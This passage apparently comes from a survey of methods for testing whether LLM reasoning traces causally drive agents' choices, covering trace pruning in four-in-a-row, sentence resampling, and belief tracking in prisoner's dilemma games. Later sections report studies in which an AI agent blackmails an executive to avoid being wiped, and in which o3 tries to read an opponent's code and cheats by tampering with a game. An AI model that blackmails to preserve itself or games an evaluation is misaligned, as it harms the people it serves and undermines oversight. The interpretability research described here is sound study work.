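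The full-tree rule also uses the heuristic's evaluation of each final position instead of the agent's. An agent might write that a line wins by force when it loses. If it then plays the first move of that line, it has acted on its lookahead, but the full-tree rule predicts that it would avoid the move. Wang's poker study distinguished wrong inputs from a misapplied rule by having agents write down their estimates. That distinction can't be made from the search trees because they contain only moves.

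### Pruning the trace

A better fit does not show that the trace caused the move, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They took traces from three models, including Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role (describing the board, analysing a candidate move, comparing candidates or announcing the decision), the candidate it belonged to, and the depth of each future move it discussed. All the paragraphs about one candidate form its branch.

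They then deleted chosen paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace, and asked for its move. They closed the reasoning before the model continued and allowed it at most 64 more tokens, so it could not rebuild the missing argument. This avoids the problem in Khanzadeh's experiment, where the agent wrote new steps after the edit. They also set the model to always take its most probable next token, which removes random variation but hides any effect too small to change which token is most probable.

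| Paragraphs removed | Moves that changed, across three models |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the chosen move's branch | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| Final decision and the largest other branch | At most 1.2% |
| As in the second row, but with the shallow paragraphs restored | 2.5–4.5% |

Removing the announcement of the decision had little effect, so these agents were not simply copying a move they had just named. Removing the chosen move's branch had a large effect, whereas removing the largest other branch changed almost no moves. The latter serves as a control because it also shortens the trace and leaves a gap. The content of the trace therefore influenced the moves, mainly through what the agent had written about the move it chose.

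To find out which part of the branch affected the moves, the researchers restored its paragraphs by depth, starting with the shallow ones, which discuss future moves only at depth 1. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, removing the final decision changed 2.1% of moves, removing the branch as well changed 32.0%, and restoring the shallow paragraphs brought the rate down to 4.1%. Restoring them therefore reversed about 93% of the increase caused by removing the branch. Adding the paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered the rate only to 3.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each candidate drives the choice and that deeper lookahead has a negligible causal effect.

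### Whether the deeper lookahead is really idle

Deleting a branch removes both the agent's evaluation of a move and most or all mentions of that move. The agent may then choose something else because the remaining text only discusses other moves. Restoring the shallow paragraphs brings back both the mentions and the evaluation, so it does not show which matters.

The choice models suggest that mentioning a move could matter a good deal. For agents that consider only a few candidates, applying the heuristic to just the listed moves predicted the final move much better than applying it to every legal move. The improvement was much smaller for agents with long lists. An experimenter could separate the effect of mentioning a move from the effect of looking ahead from it by replacing the deleted branch with a neutral line such as "(1,4) is another possible move". If most agents returned to their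 original move, the mention would have been enough to restore that choice.

Many moves also stayed the same after their branch was removed (68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% in the three models). Some were probably obvious from the board, which the prompt still shows. For example, an agent doesn't need written reasoning to block the fourth square when the opponent has three in a line. In other cases the remaining text may have pointed to the same move, since the opening paragraphs often list threats before discussing any candidate move. Because the agent could reach the same move from the board or the remaining text, the change rate is a poor estimate of how much it used the branch when it was there.

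The most serious difficulty is that a shallow paragraph can contain the result of a deep search. An agent might spend five paragraphs following (1,4) through a series of forced replies, then write, "So (1,4) is very strong." That sentence counts as depth 1 because it mentions only the agent's own next move, and paragraphs that compare candidates can count as depth 1 for the same reason. If an experimenter deletes the five paragraphs and keeps the conclusion, the agent will probably play (1,4) again. The deletion shows that the agent has almost no need for the finished text of the lookahead when it chooses a move, but the lookahead could still have shaped the conclusion while the agent was writing it.

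The choice models provide some evidence against that possibility. If deep search had determined the verdicts, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. But this evidence relies on the comparison with the incomplete trees and substituted values, so the two experiments support each other less than they appear to.

The average over all positions may also hide the effect of lookahead in the positions where it matters. In many positions, the move that looks best immediately is still best after several replies. Removing the deeper paragraphs would not change the move there, even if the agent relied on lookahead whenever it made a difference. A more revealing experiment would use only positions in which the shallow and full-tree rules favour different moves, as in the example with (1,4) and (2,3). It would also change the lookahead before the agent chose a move. For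 example, the experimenter could stop White's trace after Black's block at (1,5), insert a correct observation that the block gives Black two ways to win, and let White continue. If White used its lookahead, it would usually abandon (1,4).

The pruning experiment gives strong evidence that these traces influence moves and that a short evaluation is usually enough to do so. It is plausible but unproved that the agents' deeper search has no effect.

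### Why an agent might disregard its own search

If the agents do disregard their deeper search, Chen and colleagues see three possible reasons, which could all be true at once. First, the agents may be unable to keep track of the information minimax needs. They have to match each reply to its move and carry values back to the start, with the information scattered through thousands of words. Second, they may have learned a different way of playing, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Third, they may disregard distant positions because they can't predict them reliably, in which case relying on shallower search is a reasonable precaution.

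Results from tic-tac-toe, a simpler game, offer some support for the idea that models learn a different way of playing. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models to choose moves. The models became much better at the game, but their activations mainly reflected facts plain from the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Strategic features, such as a threat the player had to block, remained only weakly represented.

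The explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents lose track of positions, giving them an accurate board after every imagined move should make them rely more on their lookahead. If they can't carry values back through a long text, accurate boards alone would not help, but a compact table of lines and outcomes might. Chen and colleagues recommend rewarding models in training for using deep lookahead, arguing that longer traces will not improve play if the extra text doesn't affect the choice of move.

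### The comparison with human players

Chen and colleagues contrast these agents with people, whose skill at the game they attribute mainly to deeper search. The evidence comes from van Opheusden and colleagues, who inferred players' thinking from their moves. They built a program that searches ahead with a heuristic, prunes unpromising lines and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board, then fitted it to an individual player's moves. They defined the player's planning depth as the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides in the fitted program's search tree.

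In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. The same pattern appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. In further tests, the program's search trees helped predict how long players took over a move and which squares they looked at, which supported the idea that people search.

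The contrast in depth is less secure because it compares two different measurements. An agent's depth comes from its written reasoning, while a person's comes from a program fitted to their moves. The fitted depths were between 4 and 6, which van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. They attribute this to the program planning its later moves only loosely and stopping its search at random, so that it often continues after its decision has settled. When they added a rule that stopped the search once the decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise. A fairer comparison would fit the same program to the agents' moves alone, or have people think aloud and extract trees from what they said.

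Human improvement also came from more than deeper planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of the 90 points gained to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, people who had more time for each move planned more deeply but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more. This evidence supports the claim that people use lookahead, but not that it is the main source of their skill.

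The comparison also depends on how experienced the human players are. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how more than 1,000 people approached 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. A model that looked at most one step ahead accounted well for people's moves in their first game. It also explained 81% of the variation between games in people's estimates of who would win, compared with 65% for a model of an experienced player that searched about five moves deep. The difference from van Opheusden's earlier human study may be partly due to the models used, since players in that study had an estimated depth of about five even in their first session. But an LLM agent that has seen little four-in-a-row may be closer to a newcomer than to a practised player, in which case its shallow choices are less distinctive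 than a comparison with experts suggests.

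## Measuring the influence of single sentences

Deleting part of a finished trace, as in the four-in-a-row experiment, doesn't show how that part shaped the text after it. To find out which sentence changed the decision, researchers have to go back to the point where the agent wrote it and regenerate the trace from there. They developed this method mainly on maths problems and have since tried it on agents.

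### Four ways to score a sentence

Suppose a trace has 20 sentences and we want to score the eighth.

- **Forced answer.** Cut the trace just before sentence 8, add a phrase such as "Therefore, my move is", and record the move many times. Repeat with the trace cut just after sentence 8 and compare the results. The text before each cut stays fixed, and the model cannot reason any further.
- **Deletion.** Remove sentence 8 and ask for the move. The other 19 sentences stay fixed, including the 12 that the model wrote with sentence 8 in view.
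- **Resampling.** Cut the trace just before sentence 8 and have the model write the rest and choose a move, many times. Repeat from just after sentence 8 and compare. Each continuation is called a rollout. Only the text before the cut stays fixed.
- **Attention blocking.** Leave the text as it is, but stop the model from drawing on sentence 8 when it processes later tokens. Models draw on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, which an experimenter can switch off for chosen positions. Then measure how much the probabilities of the later tokens change. The wording of the whole trace stays fixed.

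Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including the effect of anything it leads the model to write afterwards. Attention blocking is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, because the wording of the sentences in between is unchanged.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Each of these methods produces two sets of probabilities to compare. Many papers summarise the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that Matton and colleagues applied to answers to changed questions. Suppose an agent cooperates in 50% of rollouts that start before a sentence and 80% of those that start after it. With P for the first set of probabilities and Q for the second, the divergence is

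D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(action) × ln[P(action) / Q(action)] = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.193, so the order matters. A sentence that lowered cooperation from 50% to 20% would also score 0.223, so the score does not show whether a sentence raised or lowered cooperation.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, and also object that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. They instead use a signed difference, which would be +30 percentage points in the example. In a game with two actions, the signed difference is easier to read and loses nothing. KL divergence is more useful when there are many possible actions, as when an agent chooses a price.

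### One trace, two rankings

Deletion and resampling can rank the same sentences in opposite orders. Take an invented agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 70% chance of another round, that writes:

1. "The opponent has copied my previous move every time."
2. "I should compare long-run totals, not just this round."
3. "Cooperating every time earns 10."
4. "Defecting every time earns 7.33."

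With the full trace, it cooperates 90% of the time. The table gives its rate of cooperation in each test.

| Sentence | After deletion | Rollouts from before it | Rollouts from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the plan | 89% | 55% | 90% |
| 4, the calculation | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Deleting the plan barely changes cooperation, because the agent can still compare the two totals. Deleting the calculation lowers cooperation by 30 points, because the agent has nothing to compare 10 against. In the resampling test, removing the plan lowers cooperation by 35 points, because the agent then often thinks only about the current round and defects. Removing the calculation has no effect in this test, because an agent that has reached sentence 3 almost always works out the other total anyway.

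Both results are correct. Deletion shows which parts of the finished text the agent's choice depends on, while resampling shows where the trace could have gone differently. Du and colleagues note that a logically necessary step can still score zero under resampling if the model would reliably have produced it anyway.

### Thought Anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, gave resampling its most widely used form. They define the counterfactual importance of sentence Sᵢ as

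importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

Here A is the final answer in rollouts that keep Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer in rollouts where the model replaces it with a new sentence, Tᵢ. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only the replacements that differ in meaning. The researchers scored how similar each pair of sentences was in meaning, much as Fish and colleagues did with sentences about price wars, and counted a pair as different if the score was below 0.8, the median in their data.

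The filter matters because a model often rephrases the same thought. In the invented trace, suppose half of the new second sentences restate the plan and lead to 90% cooperation, while the other half lead to 20%. The average is 55%, as in the table. Discarding the restatements raises the measured effect of the plan from 35 points to 70.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. They ran 100 rollouts at each sentence. Sentences in which the model planned or managed uncertainty, for instance by reconsidering an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences in which it recalled facts or calculated. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

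Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and after that sentence its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the change, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

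The filter leaves few usable rollouts for routine calculations, because their replacements tend to mean the same thing as the originals. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten usable rollouts. But small samples tend to inflate KL divergence, so the shortage is more likely to have overstated the importance of calculations than understated it.

Du and colleagues found a less clear pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the model reasoned at length and answered correctly, calculation and uncertainty-management steps were among the most likely to matter. In incorrect answers, the step stating the final answer mattered most often. In one geometry solution, two steps both begin by noting a possible error, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked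 to identify the influential steps from the text, were much less accurate than the rollouts would have allowed.

The other two methods have had a more limited role in this work. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to each sentence, the effects on later sentences agreed only loosely with those from resampling (an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. Blocking also puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

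Deleting a single sentence may not change the answer, because the trace may contain another route to it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, therefore removed steps cumulatively until the model could no longer reliably solve the problem. They first discarded everything after the point where the model could already answer, along with any step that gave the answer away. With their best method, 18–31% of the remaining steps were enough for the model to solve the problem reliably. Removing steps in random order left only slightly more, 22–33%, which suggests that many different small subsets of the steps are enough.

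These results all come from maths problems with a correct answer, and most come from small models. An agent choosing whether to cooperate may have no long calculation to plan, so the ranking of sentence types may not carry over to strategic games.

### Unnatural edits

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) moved from maths problems to decisions. They argue that many earlier experiments edited traces using text that the model would never have written. They call such text off-policy, whether a person wrote it or the experimenter copied it from another context. On-policy text is text the model could plausibly have written at that point.

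They tested the difference in two scenarios where a model threatens to expose private information. To try to deter it, they inserted sentences into its reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

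The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. The on-policy ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 25–28% of off-policy sentences and 11% of on-policy ones.

However, the model ignoring off-policy sentences cannot be the whole explanation, because it shifted its plan immediately after 62–65% of them, nearly as often as after on-policy sentences (67%). It may have returned to its original plan later. The on-policy sentences also fitted their context more closely. The model wrote "However, that's speculative" about one particular scheme, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. The experiment does not separate the effect of natural wording from that of relevance.

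Off-policy edits can still change what a model does. On maths problems, the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions, compared with 32% of resampled ones. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped whole reasoning traces between two versions of a file task, one model's actions followed the swapped-in reasoning almost completely. That model had to act immediately, so it could not return to its original reasoning by writing more. A small effect is therefore hardest to interpret when the edit is short, out of place and followed by more reasoning. The price-war sentences implanted in pricing agents' plans fit that description, so their measured effect on prices may be an underestimate.

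### Ideas that come back

Resampling one sentence has a further weakness, which is that the model may express the same idea three sentences later. If the move then stays the same, the idea may still have caused it. Macar and colleagues measure this persistence with a resilience score:

1. Cut the trace at the target sentence and have the model write on.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
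3. If it is similar enough, add one to the score, cut the trace there and repeat.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set maximum.

Suppose an agent writes, "If I defect, it will retaliate." After the first cut, the agent writes that defection would provoke punishment. After the second, it mentions the harm a feud would do. After the third, it does not return to the subject, so the resilience score is 2.

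They then recalculate the importance of the sentence using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

The condition covers only the text from sentence i onwards. If the agent mentioned retaliation in sentence 2, that mention stays in the model's context when the experimenter removes the idea from sentence 8 and everything after it. Only the score for the first mention measures what happens when the idea is absent from all of the reasoning.

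### Does stated self-preservation drive blackmail?

The main test case comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. In the version that Macar and colleagues used, an AI agent called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some reasoning traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like admissions of motive.

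Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of the six types they compared, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance++ was also negligible, at about 0.001–0.003, which is equivalent to shifting a choice between two equally likely actions by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle a threat, had more influence. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

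Those scores are low even compared with chance. Even if a sentence has no effect on an open choice between two outcomes, two samples of 100 rollouts will differ by about 0.01 on average. Scores well below this may mean that at many points nearly every rollout ended the same way, so no sentence there could have scored highly.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to after-the-fact rationalisations than to causes. They also call the result a null finding and say that it does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. That caution is justified, because the experiment removes statements of the goal but leaves other traces of it, including the emails about the wipe. A plan to expose Kyle's affair unless he cancels the wipe makes little sense without the aim of stopping the wipe, yet it is classified as planning rather than self-preservation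 unless it emphasises survival. The result is good evidence that these agents did not need to state an interest in survival to blackmail someone, but weak evidence about whether they had that interest.

A trace can also have a substantial effect even though no single sentence scores highly, because the influence is spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions and a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They took traces that had followed the hint without mentioning it, cut them off after each sentence, and pasted the partial traces into prompts without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the pasted text got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hinted traces also differed in their wording. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in them.

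### Agents in 2026

Researchers can test a motive by changing the situation that gives rise to it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did this in *Why Did My Model Do That?* with an agent running on Kimi K2.5. The agent had to improve an email to investors, and found a document showing that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the agent added a warning to the email.

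Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the agent cited most often. Removing several factors together lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but had a noticeable effect once several other reasons were removed. Sentence scores can likewise miss a reason's influence when the agent has another sufficient reason. Singh and colleagues consider these prompt edits their most effective check, but warn that it can be hard to tell what else an edit has changed. A comparable test for the blackmail case would change the prompt so that Kyle wipes some other system and leaves Alex running.

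The same two lead researchers, credited as Gerson and Aditya, applied resampling to a game. Agents played tic-tac-toe against a strong program on a 6 × 6 board, where four in a row wins. A win added 10 points and a loss or draw subtracted 1. An agent could trade points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. Commercial services do not let users restart a model halfway through its reasoning, so the researchers resampled whole actions, each consisting of some reasoning, a command and its result. They ran 20 rollouts from before and after each action in four games played by OpenAI's o3.

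In one game where o3 cheated, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed and revealed nothing about the code, but o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. In a game where o3 bought a hint, it went straight to a practice match without trying to read the code. Among rollouts with either a hint or cheating, the proportion with a hint rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over those few actions. Trying to read the code showed no such effect in GPT-5.

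With 20 rollouts on each side, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is only about two standard errors, and the researchers picked the largest changes after seeing the results. The other two games showed the same pattern, and the researchers call the evidence moderate. The experiment also cannot show whether the reasoning mattered, because resampling the action replaced both the failed command and the thoughts before it, which included a wish to avoid paying for hints. Gerson and Aditya suggest that scoring sentences could help separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the command.

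### Cost and sampling error

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, analysing one trace of that length takes 14,400 rollouts. That is roughly 30 million tokens if each rollout is about as long as the remainder of the original trace.

Fewer rollouts mean larger errors. For an action that the agent chooses about half the time, the difference between two rates has these approximate 95% margins:

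| Rollouts on each side | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |

Even 100 rollouts can miss an effect of ten percentage points, and testing 144 sentences separately at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries per trace. Du and colleagues reduce both problems by looking for lasting jumps in the probability of the final answer. If the estimates stay near 50% for ten steps and near 80% for the next ten, all 20 help to establish the change. They count a step as consequential only if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. When their smallest model reasoned briefly about maths problems, only about 2% of its steps met this criterion.

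Macar and colleagues studied a model that decides whether to interview job applicants, using a design that needs less computation. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. A reminder that the model was only deciding whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Pooling doesn't explain individual decisions, but it shows more reliably what usually matters, so it would suit a study of hundreds of prisoner's dilemma games.

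### Where one sentence ends

The scores also depend on how the experimenter divides the trace. Bogdan and colleagues used sentences, Du and colleagues used blocks separated by blank lines, and the four-in-a-row experiment used paragraphs. Longer pieces tend to score higher because they contain more. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masked 13,737 pieces of text from a model's solutions and found a correlation of 0.56 between the length of a piece and the damage from masking it. When a long plan scores higher than a short calculation, the difference is therefore partly due to length.

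Automatic division can also split text in the wrong place. The influential "sentences" in the résumé study include "Manager." and "He has a B.", the second apparently cut off at the full stop in the name of a degree. Even when the division is correct, two parts of a sentence can cancel each other out. In "It has cooperated so far, but it may be setting a trap", the first half might raise cooperation by 20 points and the second lower it by 20, so the sentence would score zero.

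This is easier to check with signed differences from plain resampling, because the effects of neighbouring pieces add up to the effect of the whole. An experimenter can score short pieces and add the scores later without new rollouts. KL scores do not add up this way, and neither do scores computed with the meaning filter, because each piece then has its own set of discarded replacements.

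## Following a belief about the opponent through the reasoning

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best move can depend on what it believes about its opponent. Scores for single sentences show where a decision changed, but not what the agent believed at that point. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore measured both the agent's belief about its opponent and its leaning towards defection throughout each trace.

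### Two questions after every sentence

The agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which Bogdan and colleagues had used for maths problems. It played 250 games of 30 rounds, with the payoffs and the 70% chance of another round from the earlier worked example. It saw only the last ten rounds and did not know when the game would end. It met each of five opponents in 50 games:

- one that always cooperates
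- one that always defects
- one that cooperates at random, half the time
- tit for tat
- grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for good

The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, ended the reasoning there, and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the kind of opponent and one about the next move. They measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. Both measurements are therefore of forced answers, and the first is of a verbal belief.

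### Before and after reasoning

The table compares the readings before the agent had written anything with those after the full trace.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 0.342 | 0.936 |
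| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit for tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Reasoning improved the agent's choice of move against four opponents and made it much worse against tit for tat. Before reasoning, the agent played well against tit for tat because it had a habit of cooperating, not because it understood that opponent. The best move is to defect against the first three opponents and to cooperate with tit for tat, so the "before" column implies a 66–73% chance of cooperating with any of these four.

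Reasoning then moved the agent towards defection against all four opponents. The probability of defecting rose by 55 to 59 percentage points against the three opponents where defecting is best, and by 36 points against tit for tat, where it is not. The effect of the traces depended on the opponent, but not enough to prevent the shift towards defection against tit for tat.

Better identification of the opponent also doesn't explain all of the improvement. Before reasoning, the agent recognised the constant defector in nine rounds out of ten but still leaned towards cooperating. After reasoning, it misidentified the random opponent in about three quarters of rounds but still usually defected, which is the best move against any opponent that doesn't react.

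### Which comes first

In round 14 of one game against the constant cooperator, the agent repeated the prompt for ten sentences. Around the eleventh, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and the probability it gave to the correct opponent began to rise. It then doubted itself several times and reread the record. The belief settled around sentence 34, about halfway through its reasoning, and the agent turned to defection within about five more sentences.

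To see whether this order was typical, Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a Granger test on the changes in the two readings from one sentence to the next. Changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse, for every opponent and at every lag they tried. The table gives the difference between the two standardised coefficients and the median point in the trace at which the belief stopped changing.

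| Opponent | Belief settled | Lead of belief over action |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 0.126 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 0.168 |
| Random | 67% | 0.049 |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 0.032 |
| Tit for tat | 88% | 0.084 |

The action settled at a median of 98%.

This is evidence that the belief changes before the choice, but it doesn't establish that the belief causes the choice. In its traces, the agent usually reviews the record, identifies the opponent, works out the payoffs and then decides. If an agent always wrote in that order, its traces would show the belief changing before the choice even if something else determined the choice.

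The 98% figure marks the point after which the reading no longer departed from its final value, but a preference can be stable long before its exact probability is. In round 14, the agent was leaning clearly towards defection from a little after the midpoint. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for the single sentence that raised a model's confidence the most. In maths, logic and science problems, that sentence was on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end, and in one model it came after only 13–23% of the tokens. The two methods could therefore give very different points of commitment for the same trace.

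Difficulty seems to matter for both exam questions and games. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier exam questions, forced answers revealed a model's choice well before its text did, but on harder ones the gap nearly vanished. In the games, beliefs about the two easiest opponents settled first.

A forced answer can also miss a decision that the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a software tool. In some cases the probes predicted this correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Nobody has run that test on these games, so the fact that the action settles late does not prove that the decision formed late.

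### How the agent talks itself into defecting

In round 17 of a game against tit for tat, the agent first raised the possibility, correctly, that the opponent was playing tit for tat. But within the first 6% of the trace, its reasoning centered on the idea that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it. The agent argued against its first guess, never returned to it, and defected.

In round 10 of a game against tit for tat, the agent made its mistake late in its reasoning. The probability of tit for tat rose and fell, then returned to nearly 1 around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, where the agent reread one of its own old defections. By sentence 75, that probability had dropped to almost zero and the probability of defecting had begun to rise, and the agent did not reconsider before it moved.

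Tirapongprasert and colleagues call this pattern premature commitment, but only round 17 is premature in the ordinary sense. In both rounds, the agent stopped questioning a wrong belief once it had formed. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), which studies questions about images, uses a stricter definition: a wrong option must take the lead by the midpoint of the trace and keep it. For one model, 33.8% of errors met this definition. Round 10 would not, and many other rounds might not either, since beliefs about tit for tat settled at a median of 88% of the way through the trace.

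In 94.6% of the rounds against tit for tat that ended with the wrong opponent identified, an earlier reading had shown the right one. The agent did sometimes find the right answer and then abandon it, but some of the early correct answers were probably luck, because the readings fluctuate and the agent named tit for tat in half of all rounds before it had reasoned at all. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many of the rounds that ended correctly had passed through a wrong answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues on similar reversals, in which longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of those cases, the model openly reconsidered before it abandoned its approach.

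A wrong belief about the opponent can greatly reduce the agent's payoff here. Suppose both players have defected for the last ten rounds. Tit for tat, a constant defector and a triggered grim opponent would all have produced that record, so the agent can't tell from it which one it faces. Defecting for good earns 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.33. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, going back to cooperation earns nothing this round and a total of 10 from the next round on, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 now.

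An agent that is unsure can cooperate once, defect in the following round while it watches for a response, and then decide. Against tit for tat this earns

0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7² × 7 = 6.93,

and against an opponent that defects whatever happens it earns 0.7 × 3.33 ≈ 2.33. The experiment is worthwhile if the probability of tit for tat is above

(3.33 − 2.33) / (6.93 − 2.33) ≈ 22%.

An agent that gave the three possible opponents equal probability would therefore cooperate. The harm comes more from the agent's certainty than from its choice of the wrong opponent. In the games, the agent grew more certain over time, whether or not it was right, and wrote fewer sentences expressing confusion. Its average probability for tit for tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and the games split into two groups. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Each defection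 also made the next record harder to interpret, so part of the lock-in comes from the game itself.

Wrong beliefs explain only part of the agent's failure to cooperate. The agent identified tit for tat in 51.4% of rounds but cooperated with an average probability of 0.352. Even if it never cooperated when its belief was wrong, it cooperated with a probability of at most 0.352 / 0.514 ≈ 0.68 when its belief was right. At least a quarter of the shortfall from full cooperation therefore arose in rounds where the agent had correctly identified its opponent's strategy.

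Testing whether the wrong turn causes the defection would require restarting the reasoning from just before it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) did this for problems with a correct answer, cutting the trace before an early mistake and letting the model continue. In one geometry problem, the model had wrongly assumed that the points of a figure lay on a circle. After the restart, it found the correct figure and the right answer. In the game, an experimenter could cut the round 10 trace either just before sentence 67 or just after sentence 75, let the model continue from each cut, and compare the resulting moves.

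### Deleting sentences from the trace

Tirapongprasert and colleagues did change the text in one experiment. They removed one sentence at a time, left the rest of the trace unchanged, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed in each later sentence. Nearby sentences affect each other more, so they divided each result by the average for sentences the same distance apart. They counted two sentences as dependent if the effect was at least eight times that average.

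In round 14, removing the sentence that summarized the opponent's cooperation shifted the model's predictions in the later sentences where it settled on a belief about the opponent. The sentences about the opponent were densely connected, apparently because several separate readings of the record supported the same conclusion. Those leading to the decision formed more of a single chain.

Since only the deleted sentence differs, this comparison gives causal evidence, but it measures changes in the predicted wording of later sentences. A deletion could make a later sentence less likely without changing the move, or change the move through small effects that each fall below the threshold. The caption to the graph for round 14 describes the action chain as developing "independently" of the sentences about belief. If that is right, the graph is poor support for the claim that the belief produced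 the defection. The researchers already had a question asking which move the agent would make, and they could have asked it again after deleting the sentences about the opponent.

Comparing the readings before and after the trace is also an intervention. But like any comparison between having a trace and having none, it can't show whether the move changed because of the belief expressed in the trace.

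### The Jacobian lens

All the readings so far depend on text the model has written or answers it gives. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for ideas the agent had not put into words. This lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

The difficulty is that a middle layer does not store information in the format that the output step expects. An older method, the logit lens, ignores this and applies the output step directly. The Jacobian lens first measures how small changes at the middle layer carry through to the end:

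J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_layer(t) is the list of activations at one position in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the list after the last layer at the same position or a later one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, J is a table of 5,120 × 5,120 slopes. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, the readout is then

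softmax(W × norm(J × h_layer)),

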